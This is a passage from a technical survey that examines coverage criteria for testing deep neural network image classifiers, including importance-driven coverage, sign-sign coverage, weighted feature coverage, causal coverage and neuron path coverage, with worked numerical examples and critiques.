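|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 36.3% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 37.9% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 66.5% | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 48.1% | 51.6% | 51.6% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

Every attack raised IDC more than noise did. Gerasimou and colleagues conclude that IDC is effective at detecting misbehaviour. Neuron coverage on LeNet-1, by contrast, stayed at 23.8% for all six suites.

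Part of the increase may have occurred because IDC partly measures how far the activations move, whether or not the network makes a mistake. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes the smallest changes it can, produced the smallest gain on LeNet-1 and LeNet-4 and tied for the smallest on LeNet-5. On LeNet-4, its gain was only 0.8 points larger than the gain from noisy images, most of which the network classified correctly. The FGSM and BIM attacks could change a pixel by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the settings on the DeepImportance project page.

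IDC also ignores how far activations lie outside the range seen in training, because it assigns every test to the nearest combination. If a neuron's highest cluster centre is 8, activations of 9 and 900 fall into the same cluster. Neuron boundary coverage, a corner-case measure from *DeepGauge*, counts the activations outside the training range. Adding BIM images to the LeNet-5 tests raised neuron boundary coverage from 7.6% to 46.2%, while IDC at m = 6 rose from 47.0% to 51.6%. A tester interested in extreme activations would need another criterion alongside IDC.

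Coverage also depends on the layer. On LeNet-5 at m = 6, the original tests scored 12.5% in the first convolutional layer, 31.0% in the second, and 37.0% and 35.8% in the two fully connected layers that follow. Adding images with noise on relevant pixels raised these scores by 3.1, 5.6, 7.2 and 7.6 points respectively. Gerasimou and colleagues take this as evidence that deeper layers extract more meaningful features, and recommend measuring coverage in the penultimate layer.

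Clustering could explain part of the pattern, since fewer clusters in a layer mean fewer combinations and a higher score. The penultimate layer of LeNet-5 scores 35.8% in this experiment but 47.0% in the noise experiment, with the same m and the same original test set. A different number of clusters could explain this 11-point gap, which is larger than the effect of adding noisy images. Anyone who reports an IDC score should therefore also report the number of combinations.

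On the project page, Gerasimou and colleagues also report that retraining the network with additional inputs, generated to increase IDC, made it more robust to perturbed images. Adding inputs with random perturbations did not help. This is more practical evidence than a higher coverage score, because it shows that the network could learn something useful from the inputs. It does not establish whether a test suite with a high score finds more faults.

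### Neurons that matter only in rare cases

Summing relevance over the training set favours neurons that matter a little on every input. Suppose one neuron has a relevance of 0.1 on each of 60,000 training images, for a total of 6,000. Another has a relevance of 5 on 60 images and 0 on the rest, for a total of 300. The first neuron ranks far higher, even though the second contributes fifty times as much to the decisions it takes part in. If the cutoff for the top m falls between them, DeepImportance drops the second neuron, and the score is the same whether or not the tests activate it.

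The second neuron would need to matter on 1,200 images, or 2% of the training set, to match the first. A neuron that is decisive for one of ten equally common digits matters on about 6,000 images, well above that threshold. The problem is therefore confined to rarer cases, such as an unusual way of writing a digit or an uncommon obstacle on a road. Testers have particular reason to check these cases because the network has had few examples to learn from. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have classes of roughly equal size, so experiments on them are unlikely to show how serious the problem is.

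The sum has two other biases. One is that confident decisions dominate the ranking, even though a small change is more likely to cause an error in an uncertain decision. Because relevance is conserved, an image with an output score of 20 contributes four times as much total relevance as one with a score of 5. Dividing each image's relevances by its output score would remove this bias. Gerasimou and colleagues mention normalised relevance as an alternative, but their experiments use plain sums.

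Relevance can also be negative. If a neuron contributes 3 to half of the decisions and −3 to the other half, its contributions sum to 0, the same as for a neuron that does nothing. Summing absolute values would count the neuron as important, but would not separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it.

Ranking neurons by their highest relevance on any single input would put the rare neuron first, with a maximum of 5 against 0.1. But a maximum is sensitive to outliers, such as the very large values that LRP sometimes produces. A high percentile would be more stable, but the 99th percentile would still miss a neuron that matters on only 0.1% of images. Ranking neurons separately for each class and combining the lists would keep neurons that matter for a rare class, but not those that matter only for a rare case within a common class. *NPC* (2022), which defines a coverage criterion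 based on paths, avoids a global ranking by selecting the most relevant neurons for each input.

Clustering can hide rare behaviour even in a neuron selected as important, because k-means groups activations by how close they are, without considering their effect on the output. Suppose a neuron's activations gather around 0 and 10, and the network's decision changes when the activation passes 9.5. Activations of 9 and 10 then lead to different decisions but belong to the same cluster. Once a test has covered a combination that includes this cluster, another test with the same combination adds nothing to the score, even if its activation is on the other side of 9.5. IDC uses relevance to select neurons, but not to set the cluster boundaries or to weight the combinations in the score.

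### Later criteria based on important neurons

Several later methods still use important neurons but replace the list of combinations. Guo, Tao and Huang (2024), in *Neuron importance-aware coverage analysis for deep neural network testing*, also identify important neurons by their cumulative contribution to decisions on the training set. They then measure how much those neurons' behaviour on a test input differs from that on the training data. They score each test individually and evaluate a whole suite with two coverage criteria based on these differences.

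A graded score for each test lets testers choose which inputs to examine or label first. IDC offers little help with this because it records only whether a test reaches a new combination, which depends on the tests that came before it. In experiments on image datasets, the new measure was up to 14.7% more accurate at picking out inputs that reveal errors than earlier measures of the same type. The coverage criteria also responded more strongly to errors than existing criteria did, on both naturally misclassified and adversarial images. The method still adds up contributions over the training set, so it can also overlook neurons that are decisive only in rare cases.

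The same researchers used a similar selection step in a method for generating tests called DeepSA, which Guo, Tao and Huang, in *Surprise Adequacy-Guided Deep Neural Network Test Inputs Generation*, published in the same year. DeepSA builds on surprise adequacy, a measure of how unusual a test's activations are compared with those in training. One version divides two distances:

surprise(x) = distance from x to the nearest training input a of the same class / distance from a to the nearest training input of another class

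Both are distances between activation vectors, and the class of x is the one the network predicts. If x is 2 units from a, and a is 4 units from the nearest input of another class, the surprise is 0.5. Surprise coverage divides the range of possible values into equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach, so the number of items no longer grows with the number of neurons.

The original measure uses all the neurons in a layer. DeepSA sums LRP relevance over the training set and keeps only the top m percent of neurons, which also shortens the calculation. Guo and colleagues tried values from 10% to 100% and checked how well the most surprising tests exposed errors. Excluding the full layer, the three best settings for each version of the measure kept between 40% and 90% of the neurons on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. DeepImportance keeps 6 to 12 of the 84 neurons in LeNet-5's penultimate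 layer, or 7% to 14%. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two methods use the neurons differently, but the result suggests that information about likely errors is spread over many more neurons than IDC can include before the number of combinations becomes unmanageable.

DeepSA also generates new tests by altering images to increase their surprise and bring the class probabilities closer together. Starting from 100 images, it produced 885 adversarial images on LeNet-4, compared with 223 for DLFuzz and 76 for DeepXplore, two generators guided by neuron coverage. On the CIFAR-10 network, its lead over DLFuzz was much smaller, at 472 to 438. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of selecting important neurons, because the methods also differ in their starting images and in what they optimise. When Guo and colleagues kept DeepSA's search but chose the starting images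 with DeepGini, which uses only the network's output probabilities, the search produced 869 adversarial images on LeNet-4 and 664 on the CIFAR-10 network, more than the 472 from DeepSA's own choice of images.

SUNTest, which Guo, Tao and colleagues, in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*, introduced in 2025, drops summed relevance altogether. It looks for "suspicious" neurons, whose activity is associated with wrong decisions. For each neuron it counts how often the neuron was active and inactive on training inputs that the network classified correctly, and on those it classified incorrectly. It then applies formulas that software engineers use to locate faulty statements in programs. One of the best known, Tarantula, gives each neuron the score

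suspiciousness = f / (f + p)

where f is the share of misclassified inputs on which the neuron was active, and p is the share of correctly classified inputs on which it was active. A neuron that is active on 90% of both groups scores 0.5. A neuron that is active on 30% of the misclassified inputs but only 1% of the others scores 0.97. A rarely active neuron can thus reach the top of the list, which is difficult under summed relevance. The score shows an association, however, so a suspicious neuron may accompany errors without causing them. The method also needs mistakes on the training data and has little to work with when a network makes almost none.

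SUNTest alters images so that suspicious neurons become more active, while favouring images that differ from one another. On eight networks, it found up to 310.5 more faults than competing generators, and between 29.2 and 80.9 more distinct types of fault. Variety in the faults matters because retraining on a thousand images that trigger the same mistake improves a network little more than retraining on a few of them. Retraining on SUNTest's images increased the average improvement in accuracy by up to 8.04% compared with the other methods.

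Another difficulty with IDC is that an uncovered combination has no readable meaning. A tester who knows that no test has put neuron 12 in its high cluster and neuron 40 in its low cluster still doesn't know which photograph to take next. Huang, Sun and colleagues proposed NSGen in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*. It translates the features that critical neurons respond to into short plain-language descriptions, joins these into a readable account of a decision, and generates new tests by comparing the account for an altered image with that for the original. On three networks and four image datasets, including ImageNet, it triggered between 21.4% and 61.2% more faults than the best existing coverage criterion for guiding such a search. Testers can check the descriptions against the image, but the descriptions' value depends on whether a few words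 can accurately capture what a neuron responds to.

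## Weighted coverage and coverage of dependencies between neurons

Importance-driven coverage picks neurons from a single layer and gives every combination of their states the same weight, even though some of those neurons are more important than others. It also doesn't measure how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. Researchers have tried to address both limitations. The earliest attempt, from 2018, adapted a rule from aviation software.

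### Test pairs in the style of MC/DC

MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) applies to decisions that combine several true-or-false conditions. Every condition must take both values, and for each one the tests must show that it can change the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use this decision as an example:

((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

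Four tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | True | False | False |
| 2 | True | False | True | True |
| 3 | False | False | True | False |
| 4 | False | True | True | True |

Together, tests 1 and 2 give each condition and the outcome both values. But all three conditions change between these tests, so a tester can't tell which one changed the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. The outcome changes in each of these pairs. Testing every combination would take eight tests.

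Sun and colleagues treat each neuron in a network as a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. The sign of a ReLU neuron replaces true and false: it is positive if the neuron's total input is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, has one coverage item for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover the pair if

- the neuron in the earlier layer changes sign between the tests,
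- all other neurons in that layer keep their signs, and
- the neuron in the later layer changes sign.

There are 10,000 such pairs between two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each. The number of pairs grows only with the number of connections, whereas the number of combinations in importance-driven coverage grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

According to *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the other neurons must keep their signs "to ensure that the change is independent". This works in a program because a condition is only true or false, but a neuron can keep its sign while its activation changes a great deal.

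An example from Sun and colleagues shows the problem. Neurons A, B and C are in one layer, and the total input to neuron D in the next layer is 2A − 7B + C. The first two rows below are their test pair. The last two rows each start from test 1 and change a single activation to its value in test 2.

| Case | A | B | C | Total input to D | Sign of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Positive |
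| Test 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 | Negative |
| Test 1, with A from test 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Test 1, with B from test 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | −13.2 | Negative |

Between the tests, A's total input falls from 0.4 to −1, so A changes sign. B rises from 0 to 2, but both values count as positive. The two tests therefore satisfy sign-sign coverage for the pair of A and D, even though B caused the change in D. Changing B alone makes D negative, while changing A alone leaves it positive.

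Sun and colleagues define three further criteria. Value-sign coverage applies when no neuron in the earlier layer changes sign. It requires a large enough change in the activation of a chosen neuron or group of neurons, and testers decide what counts as large. The other two require a large change in the later neuron's value while its sign stays the same.

Value-sign coverage isolates causes even less well. In another of the paper's examples, a neuron E has the total input −A + 4B + 9C. Between two tests, A falls from 1 to 0.5, B stays at 0, and C falls from 1 to 0, which takes E from 8 to −0.5. Sun and colleagues list A and B as a group that this test pair can cover together with E. The drop in E came entirely from C, because E would have risen to 8.5 if only A and B had changed.

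A stricter criterion could require the other neurons to keep the same activations, at least approximately, as well as the same signs. Any change in the later neuron would then be due to the chosen one, since the activations in one layer of a feed-forward network fully determine those in the next. Two inputs that meet this requirement are hard to find, and even the weaker rule about signs is hard to meet with ordinary images. In the digit classifier that Pei and colleagues studied, two images of the same digit differed on about 20 neurons on average.

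Testers therefore have to construct the pairs. Once they fix the sign of every neuron, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the network becomes linear. A linear program can then search for the input closest to an existing test that gives the required signs. Sun and colleagues use this method for small and medium-sized networks, and a gradient-guided search for larger ones. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the generated tests exposed adversarial examples, which they counted as bugs. This only weakly supports the causal part of the criterion, because a search for inputs that are close together but differ in their activations may find adversarial examples even when the change is attributed to the wrong neuron.

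*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) proposes a criterion based on triplets of neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. For any two neurons in a triplet, the tests should produce all four combinations of active and inactive, but the other neurons need not stay the same. A suite of 550 tests generated to raise this coverage reached 31%. Ordinary tests can cover these combinations without being specially paired, but the score reflects only which neurons are active together. There are also many triplets to cover, with 495,000 for two layers of 100 neurons.

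### Weighting features by importance

Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, keep every item on their list but give some more weight. The items are intervals of features, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activations. The method has five steps.

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations in a few chosen layers.
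2. Extract two to five features per layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose values are as statistically independent of one another as possible.
3. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, either of equal width or according to where the values are dense.
4. Fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model that has a node for each feature and arrows from the features in one layer to those in the next. Each node in the first layer has a table with the probability of each interval. In later layers, the table gives the probability of each interval for every combination of intervals in the previous layer.
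5. Perturb each feature in the Bayesian network and measure how far the model's probabilities move.

The weight of feature f is its share of the total movement:

w_f = δ(P, P′_f) / Σ_g δ(P, P′_g)

P is the original probability distribution, P′_f is the distribution after perturbing f, and δ measures the distance between two distributions. The sum runs over all features, so the weights add up to 1.

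To score a test suite X, Alshareef and colleagues recalculate the probability tables from the tests. An interval counts as covered if its probability is at least a small number ε. With ε at 0.01, one test is enough in a suite of 50 but not in a suite of 500. The weighted feature coverage is

WFCov(X) = Σ_f w_f × (covered intervals of f) / (all intervals of f)

An earlier criterion by some of the same researchers has the same formula, except that every feature has an equal weight.

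Suppose feature A has a weight of 0.8 and feature B has a weight of 0.2. The tests cover all three of A's intervals and one of B's three. With equal weights, the score is (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 66.7%. With the importance weights, the same tests score 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 86.7%, which is 20 points higher. If the weights were swapped, they would score 46.7%.

The weights change which test is worth adding next. Covering another interval of B adds 16.7 points with equal weights but only 6.7 with the importance weights. A tester who follows the weighted score will therefore leave B's remaining intervals until late, which is sensible only if B matters little to the network's decisions.

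The dependence variant, WFdCov, applies the same idea to the tables of conditional probabilities. Its coverage items are the entries in those tables, such as "this feature is in its first interval, given that the two features before it are in their second and third". It leaves out the first layer, which has no such tables, and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. In an example with three intervals per feature and two features per layer, a table has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 entries. One feature has a weight of 0.1730 and 26 covered entries, and the weights after the first layer add up to 0.8687, so it contributes

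(0.1730 / 0.8687) × (26 / 27) = 0.192

The four features in the later layers together score 95.1%.

An entry counts as covered if its conditional probability is at least ε. It also counts if the tests hardly ever put the feature in the entry's interval, so that a gap in feature coverage doesn't lower this score too. As a result, very small suites score well. A single test puts a feature in one of its three intervals, so the 18 entries for the other two intervals count as covered automatically. The entry that matches the test is also covered. If combinations that never occurred have a probability of zero, the table scores 19 out of 27, or 70%, after one test. The dependence score therefore means little without the feature coverage, which would be 33% here.

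### Experiments with weighted features

Alshareef and colleagues tested their method on two image classifiers, one for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images (89.03% accuracy), and one for CIFAR-10 (81.00%). Each run started with 10 or 100 correctly classified images and made up to 100 attempts to generate another test. In each attempt, the weighted version chose the uncovered interval with the highest weight, took an existing test close to it, and used a linear program to look for a nearby input that would reach that interval.

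With equal weights, the typical run ended with about 87% coverage, and only 2 of 256 runs reached 100%. Alshareef and colleagues worry that the uncovered 13% may include vital parts of the network. Weighted scores were mostly higher at both the start and the end. In one run, weighted coverage rose from 39% to 73% with 51 new tests. Calculating the weights took extra time, but the runs then converged a few percent faster.

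Alshareef and colleagues present the higher coverage as an advantage of their method. But the two versions use different formulas, and changing the weights can raise the score of an unchanged suite, as the example with A and B shows. They themselves attribute the higher starting scores to the weighting.

The way Alshareef and colleagues combine feature coverage and dependence coverage may also contribute to the weighted version's advantage. The equal-weight version multiplies the two scores. For the weighted version, they define both a product and an average, and do not specify which one the experiments use. For the feature above with 33% and 70%, the product is 23% and the average is 52%. If the weighted results are averages, part of their advantage comes from averaging the scores rather than from weighting by importance.

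They report one pair of runs in detail. Both used the Fashion-MNIST classifier, ten starting images and three PCA features per layer.

| Weights | Starting score | New intervals covered | Final score | New tests | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80.95% | 2 | 84.13% | 25 | 1 |
| By importance | 84.09% | 3 | 89.64% | 27 | 3 |

The weighted run ended 5.5 points higher than the equal-weight run, but 3.1 of those points were there before it generated any tests. Each new interval added 1.59 points with equal weights. In the weighted run, one new interval added 2.37 points and the other two added 1.59 each, so two of the three intervals that Alshareef and colleagues describe as high-weight counted no more than they would have with equal weights. Apart from the starting gap and the weights, the weighted run differed by one additional interval and two additional adversarial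 inputs, in a single pair of runs.

A fairer comparison would generate one suite with each version and score both suites with the same formula. Better still, it would count the distinct failures each suite exposes.

The weights also measure importance in the Bayesian network, a simplified model of the classifier. Perturbing a feature there shows how the network's probabilities depend on it, but not how the classifier's output would change if its activations shifted in that direction. PCA adds to the uncertainty because it selects features by how much they vary, and a feature can vary a lot without affecting the decision. Testers could check the weights by shifting the activations along each feature, rerunning the rest of the classifier and comparing the changes in its output. With at most five features in each of three layers, this would take at most 15 extra forward passes per image.

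### Coverage of inferred causal relations

Alshareef and colleagues describe the conditional probabilities in their Bayesian network as causal relationships. In *CC*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduce causal coverage (CC), which uses causal relations between neurons as the coverage items and scores a test suite by how many new ones it provides. They argue that existing criteria fail to represent how one neuron influences later ones and how neurons jointly produce a prediction. Ji's doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), describes the network as a causal graph and the relations as inferred.

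Software for causal discovery infers such relations from recorded data. ZhenlanJi's repository for *CC* lists causal-learn and pyflann, a package for fast nearest-neighbour search, among its required packages. *Causal-learn* (2023) describes a Python library with many discovery algorithms and tests of statistical independence. The PC algorithm, a classic discovery method, starts with a link between every two variables. It then removes the link between two variables if they are independent, either overall or among cases where certain other variables have the same values. Finally, it works out the direction of some of the remaining links from the pattern they form.

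The PC algorithm needs two main assumptions. The first is that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones. The second is that every real effect produces a statistical dependence, so that no two effects cancel exactly. The first assumption can fail if testers record only some of the neurons, because an unrecorded neuron may influence two recorded ones.

Discovery is also slow when there are many variables. The library's documentation, pytrad's *Getting started*, reports running times for datasets with 10 to 100 variables and 1,000 samples on a machine with eight processors. It uses a special mark for runs that take more than a day. The 84 neurons in the penultimate layer of LeNet-5 fall within that range of variables, but many image classifiers have layers with thousands of neurons. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that standard causal inference on networks has theoretical and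 practical difficulties. They added several optimisations based on knowledge about networks and describe the resulting amount of computation as moderate.

*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of a criterion called CC_w, which appears to be the same one. Its largest term multiplies the number of tests by the number of neuron pairs within each layer:

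|S| × Σ n_i(n_i + 1)/2

Here |S| appears to be the number of tests, and n_i is the number of neurons in layer i. A layer of 84 neurons has 3,570 pairs, counting each neuron's pairing with itself, and a layer of 4,096 has about 8.4 million. Memory use also grows with the square of the layer size. Considering pairs takes far less computation and memory than considering every combination of neurons, but it still takes a lot of both in wide layers.

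### Inferred relations when the wiring is known

Researchers developed causal discovery largely for fields such as medicine and economics, where experiments are often too expensive or unethical. With a neural network, by contrast, testers know every connection and its weight, can record every activation, and can change any of these and rerun the network. They also know the direction of every influence from the order of the layers.

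In a fully connected layer, each neuron affects the total input of every neuron in the next layer to which it has a nonzero weight. Testers can read these causal links directly from the weights, so an algorithm that infers links between adjacent layers can only confirm them or make mistakes. Inference could still help testers pick out, from thousands of connections, the few that make a noticeable difference on realistic inputs.

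Statistical methods can miss causal links when neurons are redundant. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and neuron D adds them up. Among inputs with the same value of B, A doesn't vary, so it appears unrelated to D, and B appears unrelated to D for the same reason. The PC algorithm would remove both links, even though changing either neuron changes D. Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the problem, because the algorithm needs many more tests to tell them apart.

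It is also unclear how a test suite can provide a new causal relation, since the network's connections are the same for every test. Additional tests can make a relation matter for the first time, for example by activating a neuron that had always been at zero. They can also make a weak correlation easier to detect. A correlation of 0.1 is far from statistically significant at the usual 5% level with 100 tests, but easily significant with 1,000. The score on a criterion that counts significant relations could therefore rise when testers add more images of the same kind. Testers could compare the gain from new tests with the gain from an equal number of ordinary ones to find out how much comes from sample size.

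For adjacent layers, intervention is so cheap that testers hardly need inference. Replacing neuron i's activation a_i with a baseline value b_i changes the total input to neuron j in the next layer by

w_ij × (b_i − a_i)

A criterion could count the connection from neuron i to neuron j as covered when setting i to a baseline value, such as zero, changes j's activation by more than a set amount on at least one test. This takes one forward pass per test and a small calculation for each connection, and it doesn't require specially constructed pairs of tests. In the example from Sun and colleagues, setting B to zero in test 2 raises the total input to D from −14 to 0 and changes its sign. Setting A to zero in that test has no effect because A is already zero. The calculation correctly attributes the change to B, although the result still depends on the baseline.

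Dependencies between neurons several layers apart are harder to measure because one neuron can influence the other along many routes. Testers then have to rerun the layers in between for each neuron they change. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) intervenes by changing a network's weights or filters to measure how individual neurons affect its predictions. Inferring dependencies without intervening avoids the unrealistic combinations of activations that interventions can create.

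Relations inferred from activations are better described as statistical dependencies until someone has tested them by intervention. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes a criterion that also accounts for relations between neurons, but it defines coverage through the distribution of a layer's outputs, which requires no causal claim. Testers who want to identify causes could use causal discovery, as they could use attribution, to shortlist neurons for intervention.

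## Path coverage for image classifiers

A dependency between neurons in adjacent layers is only a short part of the route from a network's input to its output. A criterion closer to path coverage would follow the whole route, but data flows through every neuron on every input, so researchers have had to decide what counts as a path.

### On/off patterns

The most literal counterpart to a program path is the activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU neuron is on or off for a given input. Each ReLU acts like an if-statement. Two inputs with the same pattern go through the same linear calculation, just as two inputs on the same program path run the same statements. The slides *testing DNN* match each pattern to one execution path. Checking every pattern would amount to formal verification, a proof about all possible inputs, because a solver can analyse each linear calculation exactly.

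A network with N ReLU neurons has 2^N conceivable patterns. That is about 4.7 × 10^80 for the 268-neuron digit classifier that Pei and colleagues studied, and more than 2^10,000 for an example in the slides.

Most of these patterns can be infeasible, as some program paths are. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied how many actually occur. In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, N neurons divide a d-dimensional input space into regions with one pattern each, and when N is much larger than d, the number of regions is about

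N^d / d!

Hanin and Rolnick proved that, up to a constant factor, an upper bound of the same form holds for the average number of patterns per unit of volume in deeper networks with random weights. The proof assumes that the gradients stay moderate and the neurons' biases are spread out. Along a straight line through the input space, a new pattern begins whenever a neuron switches on or off. A typical neuron switches about once, so 96 neurons produce about 96 patterns along the line, whether they are in one layer or several.

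Experiments on small, fully connected networks agreed with the formula. The researchers took two-dimensional slices through the space of MNIST images and counted the patterns in each slice by adding one neuron at a time and checking which regions it split. For N neurons, each slice contained about N²/2 patterns. A network with three layers of 20 neurons therefore had about 1,800 patterns per slice, out of 2^60 (about 10^18) conceivable ones. The number changed little during 20 passes through the training data. It also stayed within a small multiple of the predicted 4,608 when a 96-neuron network was trained to memorise random labels for points in a plane, even though more patterns would have helped with that task.

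But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the formula grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions. If a network has fewer neurons than its input has pixels, the bound is 2^N, which includes every conceivable pattern. For a fully connected network with 10,000 neurons and 784 pixels, the formula gives roughly 10^1,200 patterns, a tiny fraction of the conceivable 10^3,010 but still far too many to test. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for convolutional networks, the usual type for images, but had not verified the details.

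A coverage score based on whole patterns would therefore be close to zero for any test suite. Counting the patterns without dividing by the total would not help much, because even images of the same digit tend to activate different neurons. Nearly every new image would add a pattern, so the count would roughly equal the number of tests. Inputs that share a pattern can also be classified both rightly and wrongly, since a linear calculation can favour "cat" at one end of a region and "dog" at the other.

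### Chains of neurons

DeepPath, a 2019 criterion, uses shorter paths. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as treating the network as a weighted directed graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. A path is a sequence of neurons in successive layers, and a state path also specifies whether each neuron is active or inactive. A test covers a state path if it produces that exact sequence of states.

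Three layers of 100 neurons contain 1,000,000 chains with one neuron from each layer. Each chain has eight possible sequences of states, which makes 8,000,000 items to cover if testers count every sequence. Every test produces one sequence for each chain, so any single test covers 12.5% of the items.

Like neuron coverage, DeepPath counts activity whether or not it affects the decision. DeepCon, which the survey by Guo and colleagues also describes, accounts for the weights by multiplying a neuron's output by the weight of its connection to the next layer. It counts the connection as covered if the product exceeds a threshold. This still doesn't show whether the contribution reaches the network's output.

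*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) starts from the network's decision and traces an image's effective path, the set of neurons and connections that together lead to the predicted class. Images of different classes had distinctive effective paths, and adversarial images that changed the prediction had paths unlike those of the training images. The researchers used this difference to defend networks against attacks but did not turn it into a coverage score.

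### Critical decision paths

In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues built a coverage criterion, neuron path coverage (NPC), on a similar idea. NPC extracts each training image's critical decision path, which is the set of most relevant neurons in every layer. It then merges similar paths into a few typical ones and compares each test image's path with them.

To extract a path, NPC runs the image through the network and uses LRP to divide the score of the predicted class among the neurons. In each layer, it ranks the neurons by relevance and selects them from the top until their total exceeds a share α of the output score g(x):

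Σ R_i > α × g(x), summed over the selected neurons, all with R_i > 0

Suppose the output score is 10 and a layer has six neurons with relevances of 5, 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.6 and −0.6. With α at 0.7, the first two neurons are enough because they add up to 7.5. With α at 0.8 the path includes three neurons, and with α at 1 it includes all five positive ones. A larger α therefore gives a wider path, where width is the average share of each layer's neurons in the path.

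NPC selects neurons separately for each image, so its paths can include neurons that importance-driven coverage would drop because they are important for only a few images. NPC also uses every layer, so testers don't have to choose one.

A critical decision path is a list of neuron sets, one for each layer, and does not include the connections between neurons. The definition does not require a selected neuron to feed into a selected neuron in the next layer. The sets are linked only indirectly, because LRP calculates each layer's relevances from those in the layer above.

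### From training paths to typical paths

NPC next groups the training images by predicted class. It represents each image's path as a binary vector, with a one for every neuron on the path, and uses k-means to divide the vectors for each class into k clusters. A class such as "cat" may need several clusters because the network may recognise yellow cats and brown cats in different ways.

Within a cluster, each neuron gets a weight equal to the share of paths that contain it:

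w_t = (number of paths in the cluster that contain neuron t) / (number of paths in the cluster)

A cluster's abstract path consists of the neurons with a weight above a threshold β. If a cluster contains five paths and a neuron is on four of them, its weight is 0.8, so it is on the abstract path at β = 0.7 but not at β = 0.9. A network with n classes has n × k abstract paths, which together form what Xie and colleagues call its decision graph. Unlike a program's control flow graph, the decision graph has no branches or edges.

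Some of the clusters match visible features of the images. On MNIST, one cluster of fours contained digits that resembled nines, and one cluster of fives contained digits with a slight slant. The average overlap between the paths of two images was 0.71 within a cluster and 0.38 between clusters of the same digit, about the same as the 0.39 between different digits. On a set of ImageNet photographs, however, the average overlap was about the same within a cluster (0.546) as within a class (0.549).

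### Two coverage scores

The structural score, SNPC, compares which neurons are on the paths. For a test image x, NPC extracts the path and compares it with all k abstract paths of the predicted class, one layer at a time. If s is the set of neurons on the test's path in a layer and ŝ is the set on the abstract path, their overlap is

J = |s ∩ ŝ| / |s ∪ ŝ|

For example, if s contains neurons 1, 2 and 3 and ŝ contains neurons 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share two of five neurons, so J is 0.4. NPC divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals called buckets. With 200 buckets, each is 0.005 wide, and an overlap of 0.4 falls in the 80th. The test covers that bucket for that layer of that abstract path. For a test suite X and a network with L layers,

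SNPC(X) = (number of different buckets reached, over all abstract paths and layers) / (n × k × L × m)

A network with 10 classes, 4 clusters per class, 5 layers and 200 buckets has 10 × 4 × 5 × 200 = 40,000 coverage items. A test is compared only with the four abstract paths of its predicted class, in five layers each, so it can cover at most 20 items, or 0.05%. Full coverage would take at least 2,000 tests. A suite in which every image gets the same prediction cannot exceed 10% coverage, however varied the images are, so the score depends partly on how evenly the predictions are spread across classes.

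Some buckets can never be filled because the overlap is a ratio of two whole numbers. In a layer of ten neurons, the overlap can take only 32 different positive values, such as 1/10, 1/9 and 2/9, and an overlap of zero doesn't fall in any bucket. For one abstract path, then, at most 32 of the layer's 200 buckets (16%) can be covered. The true limit is lower because the abstract path is fixed. If it contains three of the ten neurons, only 19 positive values are possible, which limits the layer's coverage to 9.5%. Using fewer buckets would raise the limit but make the score coarser in wide layers.

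The activation-based score, ANPC, also considers how strongly the neurons respond. For each cluster of the predicted class, NPC finds the training image x′ whose path is most similar to the test's. It then measures the distance between the two images' activations, using only the neurons on the abstract path:

D = ‖A(x, p̂) − A(x′, p̂)‖

Here A contains the activations in one layer of the abstract path p̂. If two neurons in that layer are on the path, with activations of 1.2 and 0.5 on the test image and 0.9 and 0.1 on the training image, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. NPC divides the range from 0 to an upper bound U into m buckets, and the rest of its formula matches SNPC's. Xie and colleagues set U to 2.0 and m to 200, so a distance of 0.5 falls in the 50th bucket.

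Distances above U fall in no bucket, so a test can be too unusual to count. The same U applies to every layer, although distances tend to be larger when a path contains more neurons. If 400 neurons each differ by slightly more than 0.1, the distance exceeds 2.0 and the test covers no bucket in that layer, but two neurons could each differ by 1.4 and still be within the range.

### Degrees of similarity

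The items that the SNPC formula counts are degrees of similarity to paths seen in training, not the distinct paths that the tests follow. The survey by Guo and colleagues nevertheless describes SNPC as the proportion of unique critical decision paths that a test suite exercises.

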